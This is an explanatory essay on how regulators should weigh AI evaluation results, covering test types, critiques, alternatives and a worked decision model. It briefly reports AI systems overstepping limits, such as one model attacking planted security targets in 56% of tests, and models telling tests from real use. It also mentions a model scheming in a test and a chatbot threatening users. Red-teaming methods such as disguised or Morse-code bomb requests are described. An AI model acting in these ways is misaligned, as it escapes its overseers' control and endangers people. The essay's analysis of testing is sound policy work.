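# How much weight regulators should give to AI test results

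## What AI evaluations are and what it means to rely on them

An AI evaluation, or test, is a planned procedure that measures what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects the people who use it. Regulators care most about tests of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that rank among the most capable of their time and can write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies test these models before releasing them, some governments also test them, and lawmakers in Europe and California have begun to write such tests into law. Regulators must then decide how much a test result should change what they do about a model.

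The question is pressing in late 2026 because models are gaining dangerous abilities quickly while the tests for those abilities are getting harder to run well. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in April, and that by December two models had broken into a much better protected one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

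### The kinds of evaluation

AI evaluation has no settled vocabulary. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London interviewed 16 experts for *Under the radar?* (2024) and found no agreement on what "evaluation" covers. Some meant tests of the model alone, while others included studies of its effects on users and society. Most distinguished evaluation from audit, which can also cover how a company develops and governs its models. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from risk assessment. A risk assessment sets out in advance which harms could occur and how bad they would be, whereas an evaluation checks by experiment whether and how often something goes wrong.

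A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model, so that anyone can compare models' scores. ExploitBench, for instance, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model, Astra, scored 100% on it.

In red teaming, people or other AI models attack a system in whatever way they can think of to find its flaws, rather than working through a fixed list of questions. A red teamer might ask a chatbot for bomb-making instructions and, if it refuses, disguise the request and try again. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave such instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw found only after release.

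Benchmarks and red teaming are methods. Testers can use either to study a model's capabilities or its propensities.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when pushed to do its best. Testers do this through elicitation, which means supplying tools, time and repeated attempts, and often switching off the safeguards that would make the model refuse. Zero Energy, the better-protected network that models breached in December, is a test of this kind. AISI built it without planting any way in, put it through a security design review, and disabled the models' cyber safeguards. AISI explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it wanted to see whether a model could find and exploit an attack path on its own. Both Astra models did so in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

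A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking test called ExploitGym, placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, and watched whether a model would attack those targets instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable hacker, never did. A model can therefore be more capable of an attack than another model but less inclined to attempt one. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes propensity measurement as less developed than capability measurement, and introduces scales for tendencies such as risk aversion and answering questions beyond the model's knowledge. It reports that models with similar capabilities but different tendencies performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways.

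An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Ideally, researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, so that they can attribute a difference in results to the AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) used this method for laboratory work, with an AI system that handled video, voice and text. It argues that such a study should record success at several points in the laboratory procedure and observe how people use the AI, instead of asking only whether uplift occurred.

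*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the word "uplift". A paper from the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, while the British institute uses the word to mean help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. A regulator who reads "no significant uplift" in a company's report has to find out which of these the company measured.

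### From a feared harm to a decision

To see how a test result comes about, suppose a regulator fears that criminals will use a new model, M, to black out a region by attacking its electricity company. The regulator wants a test of whether M makes this possible.

Before anyone writes code for a test, someone has to define the harm by judging which attack and which attacker to test for. A lone criminal with little skill needs M to do nearly everything, while a well-funded gang may need it for one difficult step, so the two cases call for different tests.

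*The task.* The testers build a simulated company network and divide the attack into 20 steps, from the first foothold in the office computers to control of the power switches. They must decide how closely the network should resemble a real one, whether to plant weaknesses in it, and whether human defenders will be on watch. These choices limit what a result can show. Claude Mythos Preview's success in April on the weakly defended one of AISI's two networks could not show what the model would do against Zero Energy's stronger controls.

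*The set-up.* Next the testers choose which version of M to test, which tools it gets, whether its safeguards are on, and how long it may work. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) treats these conditions as part of what defines the system under test. Running time can change the result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with unusually large budgets of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the budgets were roughly ten to a thousand times the usual size. For the April network, whose attack has 32 steps, the limit was 100 million tokens per attempt. Scores rose substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity, and newer models made better use of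 the larger budgets. If M fails on a small budget, the reason may be that it ran out of tokens.

*The score.* In ten attempts, M completes the whole attack twice and gets through 13 of the 20 steps on average. The testers can accurately report a success rate of 20%, average progress of 65%, or just that M can carry out the attack. They also have to ask whether the tasks or their solutions were in M's training data, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI worried that contamination may have affected Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs.

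A *threshold* is the score at which a test result counts as an alarm, meaning that it shows signs of the danger tested for. A result that shows no such signs is a pass. M passes if the threshold is success in half of all attempts, but the same ten attempts raise an alarm if the threshold is a single success.

Many real thresholds are written in words rather than numbers, so applying them takes further judgement. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but OpenAI puts no number on "many" or "hardened". It concluded that Astra had reached this level after expert-led trials in which the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The security company Irregular, which ran its own tests for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, judged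 that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular used different targets, so both may be right about what they saw, but a regulator applying a threshold would still have to choose between their readings.

*The decision.* The regulator can allow the release of M, limit it to vetted users, demand stronger safeguards, ask for more tests, or block it. It needs more than the score to choose. If the testers switched off M's safeguards, the regulator has to estimate how much protection those safeguards will provide in public use. It may also ask whether criminals can already get the same help from another model. In Astra's case, OpenAI made the first decision itself. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it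 strengthened protections, and planned to open the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first.

### Who runs the tests and who reads them

Developers test their own models, as OpenAI did with Astra, and government institutes such as AISI also run tests. Third-party evaluators such as Irregular are neither developers nor regulators. They commonly work under contract to the companies whose models they test, which worries some legislators. Still, nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026).

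A wider range of people read AI test results than run the tests. An engineer wants to know whether yesterday's change broke anything, a customer wants to choose a model, and a scientist wants to see where the field stands. Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that regulators sometimes adopt evaluations that others designed for such purposes. These evaluations can be poorly suited to regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2024 that existing tests seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the public interest.

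Regulators can use test results in several ways, which the Ada Lovelace Institute ranked by how workable they were at the time. The most workable was exploring which risks deserve attention, followed by investigating a particular model or company. The least workable was mandatory testing before a model goes on sale. The strictest version of this is a release gate, which lets a company release a model only if its test results are acceptable.

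Test results can also lead to action that does not change or restrict the model, such as advice to the possible victims of an attack. After GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

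### What "weight" means, and what "less weight" can mean

The weight of a test result is how far a regulator lets it change a decision. Suppose that before any test the regulator would have limited M to vetted users. The weight of a pass is how far it moves the regulator from there towards general release, and the weight of an alarm is how far it moves the regulator towards a ban. If the decision would be the same either way, the result has no weight, and Manheim points out that information that changes nobody's actions is, in a formal sense, worthless. A release gate gives results close to the most weight possible, since a single bad result can be enough to stop a release. In most uses, a result has some weight but less than that, and leads to more tests, closer monitoring, or a condition on who gets access.

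How much weight a regulator gives a test result depends on more than whether it believes the result. It may be sure that a test was sound and still give it little weight because the decision depends on something the test did not measure, such as whether M's safeguards hold. It may also act on a result it considers uncertain if waiting looks worse. In August 2026, with only preliminary results on Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and the company began to respond before it had a firm finding.

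People who say that tests deserve less weight can mean three things, and the policies that follow are not alike.

They may mean that a regulator should take less reassurance from a pass. If M fails to complete the attack, the regulator would still limit it to vetted users, or ask for further evidence before lifting that limit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. That is a reason to doubt a pass but not an alarm, since a model that breaks into a network during a test has the ability to do so. Discounting passes tends to make regulation stricter, because it keeps in place restrictions that a pass would otherwise have lifted.

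They may instead mean that a regulator should give less weight to alarming results, which tends to loosen regulation. For example, M completes the attack, but the regulator notes that nobody was defending the network and that the safeguards were off, so it allows release on easier terms than it would based on the score alone.

Or they may mean that both passes and alarms should count for less beside other evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that policymakers supplement capability thresholds with evidence about how a company governs its models and whether outsiders can check its claims. Regulators can also use reports of incidents after release. Discounting both kinds of result moves the decision on M closer to what the regulator would have decided without the test. That depends on the other evidence and, where that is thin, on the legal default. Discounting then leads to more restriction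 if a company must show that a model is safe before releasing it, and less if the company may release it until somebody shows that it is dangerous.

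## The arguments for and against giving test results less weight

Most published arguments for giving AI tests less weight are about how a model can do well in a test and still be dangerous in use. Defenders of testing mostly argue about what regulators will do if they set aside the evidence they have and wait for better evidence. A reader can therefore accept much of both cases, and think that today's tests are poor but that regulators should still act on them.

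### Tests without a theory

The most sweeping objection is that AI testers have no scientific theory that would let them generalise from their results. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A test can assure a regulator of safety only if a causal theory links the cases in the test to the cases that will come up in use.
2. Nobody has such a theory for deep learning, the technique behind all the leading AI models.
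3. So no test can currently assure a regulator that such a model is safe.

Car crash tests are an example of testing that relies on a causal theory. American rules require these tests mainly at 35 miles an hour. By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, so a slower crash puts less force on the same car. A car that protects its passengers at 35 will therefore also protect them at 20, without the need for a separate test at that speed. Drug trials use theory in a similar way. Because body weight affects how a drug acts, researchers choose patients of different weights and expect the results to carry over to similar patients in the future.

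A deep learning model has billions of internal numbers, which training adjusts to fit patterns in data, and researchers mostly cannot tell which features of a request the model responds to. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with three dangerous requests and three harmless ones. The toy refuses only the dangerous ones. But the word "help" happens to appear in every dangerous request and in none of the harmless ones. A toy that refuses any request containing that word would get full marks, yet it would explain bomb-making to a child who asked for "instructions" instead. Stanovsky and colleagues doubt that a longer list of requests would solve this, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes end up fitting it to coincidental patterns in the test.

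They also consider the objection that drugs and cars are uncertain too, and agree that some drugs have side effects nobody can explain. But they argue that when a drug does harm, scientists can correct the theory that misled them, while deep learning has no theory to correct.

The first premise seems too strong. A drug trial can be informative even if nobody knows how the drug works, as long as its patients resemble the people who will take the drug. An AI tester can likewise sample real users' requests and estimate how often the model fails on such requests. That estimate doesn't hold for attackers, because they look for requests that the sample left out.

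Some evidence also counts against the second premise, or at least against what Stanovsky and colleagues conclude from it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents a method for predicting whether a model will succeed at a new task. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the method describes tasks and models in terms of abilities such as reasoning and domain knowledge, then compares what the task requires with what the model can do. In a study of 15 models and 63 tasks, it predicted results on new tasks and new benchmarks better than rival statistical methods did. So testers can generalise to some extent without a full causal theory. But a regulator who fears one bomb recipe in a million conversations needs to rule out a rare disaster, which is harder than predicting ordinary successes.

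The remaining argument is a strong reason not to treat a pass as an assurance of safety, but a much weaker reason to discount a test that reveals a dangerous capability. If model M completes the attack on the simulated electricity company, the regulator knows that it can, even without a theory of deep learning. If M does not complete it, a theory would help the regulator judge whether another prompt, tool or budget would have led to success. Stanovsky and colleagues also limit their claim to malfunctions and set aside misuse by criminals.

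### Risks that tests miss

A more modest criticism is that tests cover too little. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that benchmark scores are an unreliable basis for rules if contamination and saturation are widespread. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, so it no longer separates them. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) accepts that tests of AI agents give "directional signal" but argues that researchers overstate its precision and validity. It also cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The analysis leaves out purpose-built tests, such as OpenAI's check on whether its models attack security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Still, high scores on the benchmarks it covers should not reassure a regulator worried about loss of control.

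The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded in 2024 that evaluations alone cannot establish whether a model is safe, partly because safety depends on who uses the model, through what interface and with which tools. After a model is tested, a customer can also override its safety features by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small specialised dataset. And companies can choose which evaluations to run.

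The institute wanted regulators to use tests alongside incident reports, codes of practice and monitoring after release, rather than alone. It also wanted more investment in testing and new powers to block releases that appear unsafe, partly because its interviewees said that bad results did not always change what companies did. A regulator who took this advice would rely less on passing results and do more in response to bad ones.

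### The example of drug approval

People who want governments to license AI models often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine how well the comparison holds. The FDA practises what they call approval regulation: a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company can go further. They list six conditions that make this workable for drugs: the regulator can identify the product and the firms that make it; scientists can measure the risks; the regulator can see whether a firm has run its tests; it is hard to develop and sell a drug in secret; the industry is small enough to oversee; and doctors and other professionals help to enforce the rules.

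Frontier AI fits these conditions badly. A drug molecule stays the same, but people can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools, so it is unclear when a changed model counts as a new product. Measurement is a bigger problem, because researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate its probability, while AI catastrophes have no well-established warning signs. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell note that financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce oversees AI developers.

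The argument is that an FDA-style release gate gives test results a great deal of weight and works only under conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet. Carpenter and Ezell stress that this does not make such a gate impossible for AI, since the FDA did not start with those conditions either. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs already on the market and remove them. Review before sale came in the 1930s and the requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, while pharmacology and the statistics of clinical trials developed alongside. Approval rules can also help create the science they depend on, because a firm that needs the regulator's consent will run more tests than it would for its own purposes.

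That history is less reassuring if the first serious mistake could be irreversible. Drug regulators learned from disasters that societies survived, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape.

### When companies' tests become standards

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) focuses more on who gains authority from tests than on whether the tests are accurate. Technical standards, such as those for medical devices, get their authority from a process in which experts and affected groups reach agreement. AI evaluations have mostly not gone through such a process, and the companies that sell AI design many of them. When officials and companies talk about evaluations as though they were standards, the companies gain the authority of standard-setters. Decisions about child safety or discrimination then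 pass from experts in those fields, and from the public, to AI engineers.

One of Abdu and Jacobs's examples is testimony that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave to a US Senate subcommittee. Amodei said that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with that for aeroplanes and cars, and called for funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation. The passage they quote asks only for research that would make a testing regime effective, not for delay, so the example is weaker than they suggest. It does show how easily people can use the immaturity of testing as a reason to put industry's expertise first.

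The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but El Filali and Bedar point out that it gives little guidance on what an evaluation should contain. They see a reason for leaving this out, since detailed technical rules would quickly go out of date.

Abdu and Jacobs write that "governance by evaluation is not the problem". They propose that agreed standards should come before the tests that check them, with the public represented in setting both. A regulator can act on this by treating a test that a company designed itself differently from one whose purpose and threshold were settled in public, although the objection does not show that either result is wrong.

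### Acting on imperfect evidence

Manheim thinks both trusting evaluations and ignoring them are mistakes. Policymakers will make decisions about AI whether or not they have good information, and if they disregard tests, they will rely on impressions or the default. They can learn something even from a bad evaluation if they understand what it measured. Manheim therefore prefers using imperfect results to making policy without evidence.

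Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that M can black out a region. Its test raises an alarm for 60% of models that have this ability and for 10% of those that do not. Although this is a poor test that misses four in ten dangerous models, an alarm should still raise the regulator's estimate to 72%, and a pass should lower it to 16%. Ignoring the test would waste that information. But if the regulator wrongly believes that the test catches 95% of dangerous models, a pass will lower its estimate to about 2%, and it will think M far safer than the evidence supports.

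*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against making regulation wait for strong evidence. It argues that the existing evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to measure. It also argues that much of the missing evidence will appear only if rules require companies to produce it, and that industries facing regulation have a record of demanding more proof to delay it. It concludes that a shortage of evidence is often a reason to regulate.

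Casper and colleagues cite tobacco and fossil fuels as cases where demands for more evidence served to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, arguing against action on climate change, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues place both quotations beside one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed an AI bill in California, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green's statement that "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green had helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of delay as its head of research, and later turned against it.

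These precedents show that calls for evidence can be a tactic, but not that any particular call is one. People remember tobacco and fossil fuels because the harms were real, and they are less likely to remember a feared harm that never arrived. The evidence was also more advanced in those cases. By the time of the 1965 testimony, the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas there is no equivalent finding for some of the most serious AI risks.

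Regulators have also worried about the wrong thing in the past. In the early days of steam trains, the authorities feared that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who tell this story in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), still want governments to make rules now, expecting to revise them, because doing nothing is also a decision with consequences.

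The stronger part of Casper and colleagues' case holds whatever anyone's motives are. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from the incident even if they were willing to wait for evidence. Casper and colleagues also cite the space shuttle Challenger to caution against relying on a clean record. It had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

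### Alarms that change nothing

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that each alarming test result that has no effect on a release makes the next one easier to ignore, which is a problem for defenders of testing. Writing when OpenAI's o1 model was new, Leicht imagined a later debate in which opponents of regulation would say that testers had worried about o1 too, but OpenAI had released it anyway and no harm had followed.

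One difficulty is that people can interpret the same test result differently. If a model schemes against its instructions in a test, people who were already worried conclude that the model is dangerous, while sceptics conclude that the testers prompted it to misbehave. Leicht also thinks testers have been unclear about their claims. If their results show serious danger now, they should be calling for the release to stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, dramatic publicity will make testers less credible when a model really is dangerous. Leicht proposes that testers accompany each result with a recommendation, anywhere from no release to release without limits, and say whether the result concerns this model or future ones.

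The law has changed little since then. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six of them in binding law. Only two of those six, in the EU and South Korea, impose an evaluation mechanism on the model's developer. Companies do sometimes act on warnings, as when OpenAI voluntarily held back parts of Astra's release.

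Leicht's worry is relevant to how regulators should discount alarms. A regulator may have good reason to discount a particular alarm, for example because nobody was defending the simulated network. But if it does this often and without explanation, people will learn that alarms do not matter. Regulators can make this less likely by saying in advance how they will respond to an alarm and explaining any exception.

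### What follows from immature science

Nearly all of these writers agree that the science of AI testing is young, but they draw different conclusions. Some want less regulation, at least for now. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would not depart from existing rules until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. The immaturity of the science justifies waiting only if existing law is good enough in the meantime.

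Others would demand much more of companies. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, notes that leading AI experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction but disagree about how likely that is. It argues that when experts disagree about a danger of that size, companies should have to prove that their work is safe before continuing, whereas evaluators let them carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. This argument needs its own extra premise, that wrongly allowing AI development would be far worse than wrongly halting it.

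One commenter on the essay replies that drug regulation began with the same burden of proof, which moved to drug makers only after a disaster and decades of weaker rules. The commenter sees AI testing as groundwork for a similar change. Another notes that a law is easier to pass if organisations able to carry it out already exist. Both replies concern how to get stricter rules, and neither shows that companies should have the benefit of the doubt now. The essay's point about extinction is a reason to doubt that there is time for a gradual approach.

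The EU has already treated doubt about whether a technology works as a reason to ban some uses of it. Its AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) connects the ban to a passage in the Act about the scientific limitations of such systems.

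The immaturity of the science affects what kind of regulation makes sense, but does not by itself favour more regulation or less. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

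Casper and colleagues list 15 measures, including registering frontier models, reporting internal and external risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They reply to the complaint that this would burden companies by saying that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. Others fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that evidence is meant to inform policy, and that it would lead to stricter rules only if it persuaded policymakers.

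Process rules still need some justification. Requiring tests that reveal nothing creates costs and false confidence. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) says evaluations under the EU's AI Act should provide meaningful information about risk without overburdening developers. A measure must be at least minimally effective to count as suitable. A regulator should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn from a test before requiring it.

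Mukundan and colleagues write mainly about AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants, but one of their principles is also useful for regulators' substantive decisions. When evidence supports only a range of possibilities, the regulator should ask whether its action would be justified across the whole range. If tests leave it unclear whether M could carry out an attack easily, with difficulty or not at all, limiting M to vetted users for three months may be reasonable in all three cases. Unrestricted release is reasonable only if M could not carry out the attack, and a permanent ban perhaps only if it could do so easily. The uncertainty then favours the temporary limit, which the regulator can choose without claiming to know which case is true.

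### What would replace the tests

Critics of testing propose several alternatives for regulators. All of them rely less on AI tests than a rule that systems must pass tests before release, but they still need evidence. For example, Mukundan and colleagues argue that an employer who replaces an AI score with job interviews still has to show that interviews measure what matters.

Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval wherever a malfunction would be too serious to accept, as in medical devices or border control. A person would have to oversee the system and answer for the result, however well the model did on benchmarks. This avoids the need to predict every failure in advance, but it assumes that the person will notice failures. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that the human could become a "rubber stamp", and call for research on keeping people engaged. Checking whether people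 do notice failures means giving them a mixture of good and bad AI recommendations and counting how many of the bad ones they reject, which is itself a kind of evaluation. Human approval also does little about misuse, because a criminal who uses M to attack an electricity company is the one giving the approval.

The same proposal would have governments regulate uses instead of individual models. Dangerous uses would need human approval, while other uses, such as games and spam filters, would carry a label warning users how the system might fail. Regulators would not have to start again with each new model, but they would still have to know which uses are dangerous, and somebody would have to discover the failures that the labels describe. The labels would need testing too, because some studies question whether cigarette warnings work, as Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge. Rules on uses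 suit hospitals and banks, which have known purposes and reputations to protect, but they are weaker where the danger comes from people who ignore rules.

Under liability, courts weigh the evidence after someone has been hurt, so they can examine an actual injury instead of a forecast. Stanovsky and colleagues use thalidomide to show how much harm can happen first. The morning sickness drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies after regulation had failed to stop it. A claimant may also have to show that the AI caused the harm and that the developer was careless, which depends on records the developer controls. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting known dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers can use the documents. They propose requiring developers to keep such records and letting courts compare them with those of competitors. Test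 results would be among the most useful of these records, so liability works better with testing.

Disclosure rules make fewer assumptions, because a regulator can require a company to report its tests and incidents without deciding what they prove. But the regulator needs a way to find out whether the reports are complete, and outsiders need access to check them. Ho describes an AI startup that offered a licence to a leading law school with experts in AI governance on its staff. The terms prohibited the school from carrying out any "test or review" of the product. Regulators also need to enforce promises to supply information later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

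A halt until safety is shown needs the least evidence to begin, since its supporters consider expert disagreement about extinction risk enough, but enforcing it would take a lot of evidence. Carpenter and Ezell note that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the owners of large data centres may be able to detect it. They also note that more efficient methods could let smaller organisations train such models, and that developers could move to countries with weaker rules.

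The hardest question about a halt is how it would end. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe, partly through tests. But if Stanovsky and colleagues are right, no current test can show this, and the halt would have to last until researchers understood much better why models behave as they do. Some supporters would welcome a halt that long. It would mean giving up the benefits of more advanced AI for an unknown number of years, and whether that is justified depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which the experts disagree about.

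## Name the decision and count the cost of each error

The same test result can deserve more weight in one decision than in another. Suppose model M completes the simulated attack on the electricity company once in ten attempts. That is a good reason to test M for another month, but a poor reason to fine its developer. A regulator therefore has to name the decision, and work out how much harm would come from acting wrongly and from wrongly failing to act, before deciding how much weight to give the result.

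A test gives a false pass when it clears a dangerous model, and a false alarm when it flags one that is not dangerous. "Dangerous" has to be defined for the decision at hand. Suppose the regulator wants to know whether criminals could use the version of M that goes on sale to black out a region. If they could not, an alarm is false for that decision, even if the testers accurately recorded what M did with its safeguards off.

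### Six uses for a test result

When a regulator uses a test to choose which models to examine further, a false alarm takes some of the testers' time, and the regulator can drop the matter once a second test comes back clean. A false pass does little harm if a later check will catch the model, but can do great harm if nobody will look at it again. The regulator can therefore set the test to flag models readily, as long as staff can keep up with the flags. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes false alarms overwhelming staff at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools and uses AI judges to check their output. Only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct, so analysts had to read about 170 flags to find one real failure. The company then began flagging an answer only if it failed every one of several repeated checks, chose a judge model to suit each check,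 and softened the scoring rules. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a set of severe failures created to test them.

When a regulator decides whether M can be released, a false pass may give criminals a tool for attacking power stations. If the developer runs M on its own servers, it can withdraw access, but if it has published M for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. A false alarm deprives the public of a useful model, including electricity companies that would have used it to find their own weaknesses. The regulator can lift the block after more tests, but it cannot make up for the months of lost use.

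*Setting conditions of use.* El Filali and Bedar list several responses between deploying a system and blocking it, such as limiting what the system may do on its own or sending its work to a human reviewer. A false pass makes the conditions too loose, but the remaining ones still limit the harm. A false alarm subjects honest users to identity checks or slower service. The regulator can tighten or loosen most conditions quickly, so it can act on weaker evidence than it would want for a ban.

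*Informing new rules.* A false pass may persuade legislators that a danger is years away, and a false alarm may burden every developer with a rule against a danger that does not exist. Laws are slow to change, so either mistake can last. An error in one test matters less here because legislators can look at results from many models, unless all the tests share a flaw. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies one possible flaw. Developers test for simpler abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they see them. Nobody can yet predict how large the gap between the two will be, or whether there will be one, so a clean result on such a test is a weak reason to delay a rule.

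*Supporting enforcement.* A regulator that acts on a false alarm may fine a company that did nothing wrong. A court can overturn the fine, but the company's reputation may not recover. A false pass lets an offender go and encourages others. Regulators can reduce both harms by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a regulator that does this, with low, medium and high responses for incident rates of 5%, 15% and 25%. Its measures range from published advice to sanctions. Even an audit cuts research efficiency by 15% for three rounds. These figures are assumptions, but a real investigation would also burden an innocent company.

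*Informing the public.* The consortium MLCommons runs a safety benchmark that gives each system a single overall grade. *AILuminate* (2025) explains that the grade is for people without technical training who decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. A false pass could lead a school to buy an unsafe chatbot, and a false alarm could lead it to reject a good one. The benchmark's designers concentrated on avoiding false passes, and built their automatic scorer to miss as few harmful answers as possible. They also grade systems against the best ones accessible at the time, so a good grade does not mean a system is safe in absolute terms. A publisher can correct a mistaken grade, but many people who saw the original will miss the correction.

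### When to block a model

Suppose a regulator can only release M or block it. Let *p* be the probability that M is dangerous, given everything the regulator knows, including the test result. Let *B* be the loss from blocking a safe model and *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous one. Releasing a safe model or blocking a dangerous one is correct and counts as zero loss.

If the regulator releases M, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. If it blocks M, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *B*. It should block when the first is larger:

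*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*

Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *L*) > *B*, so the regulator should block when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same rule in terms of odds. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*. If releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. At that threshold, the regulator should block many models that are probably safe.

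The following example is invented. Before any test, the regulator thinks that 10% of models like M are dangerous. Its test has a sensitivity of 70%, meaning that it raises an alarm for 70% of dangerous models, and it also raises an alarm for 5% of safe ones. For every 1,000 such models, the regulator can expect these results:

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 70 | 30 | 100 |
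| Safe models | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Of the 115 models that raise an alarm, 70 are dangerous, so a model that raises an alarm has a 61% probability of being dangerous. Of the 885 that pass, 30 are dangerous, or 3.4%. When *L* = 20*B*, the threshold is 4.8%, so the regulator should block M after an alarm and release it after a pass.

The test also lowers the total cost of errors. Without it, the regulator would have to block all 1,000 models, because 10% of them are unsafe and that is above the threshold. Blocking the 900 safe models would cost 900*B*. With the test, the regulator wrongly blocks 45 models and wrongly releases 30, at a total cost of 45*B* + 600*B* = 645*B*.

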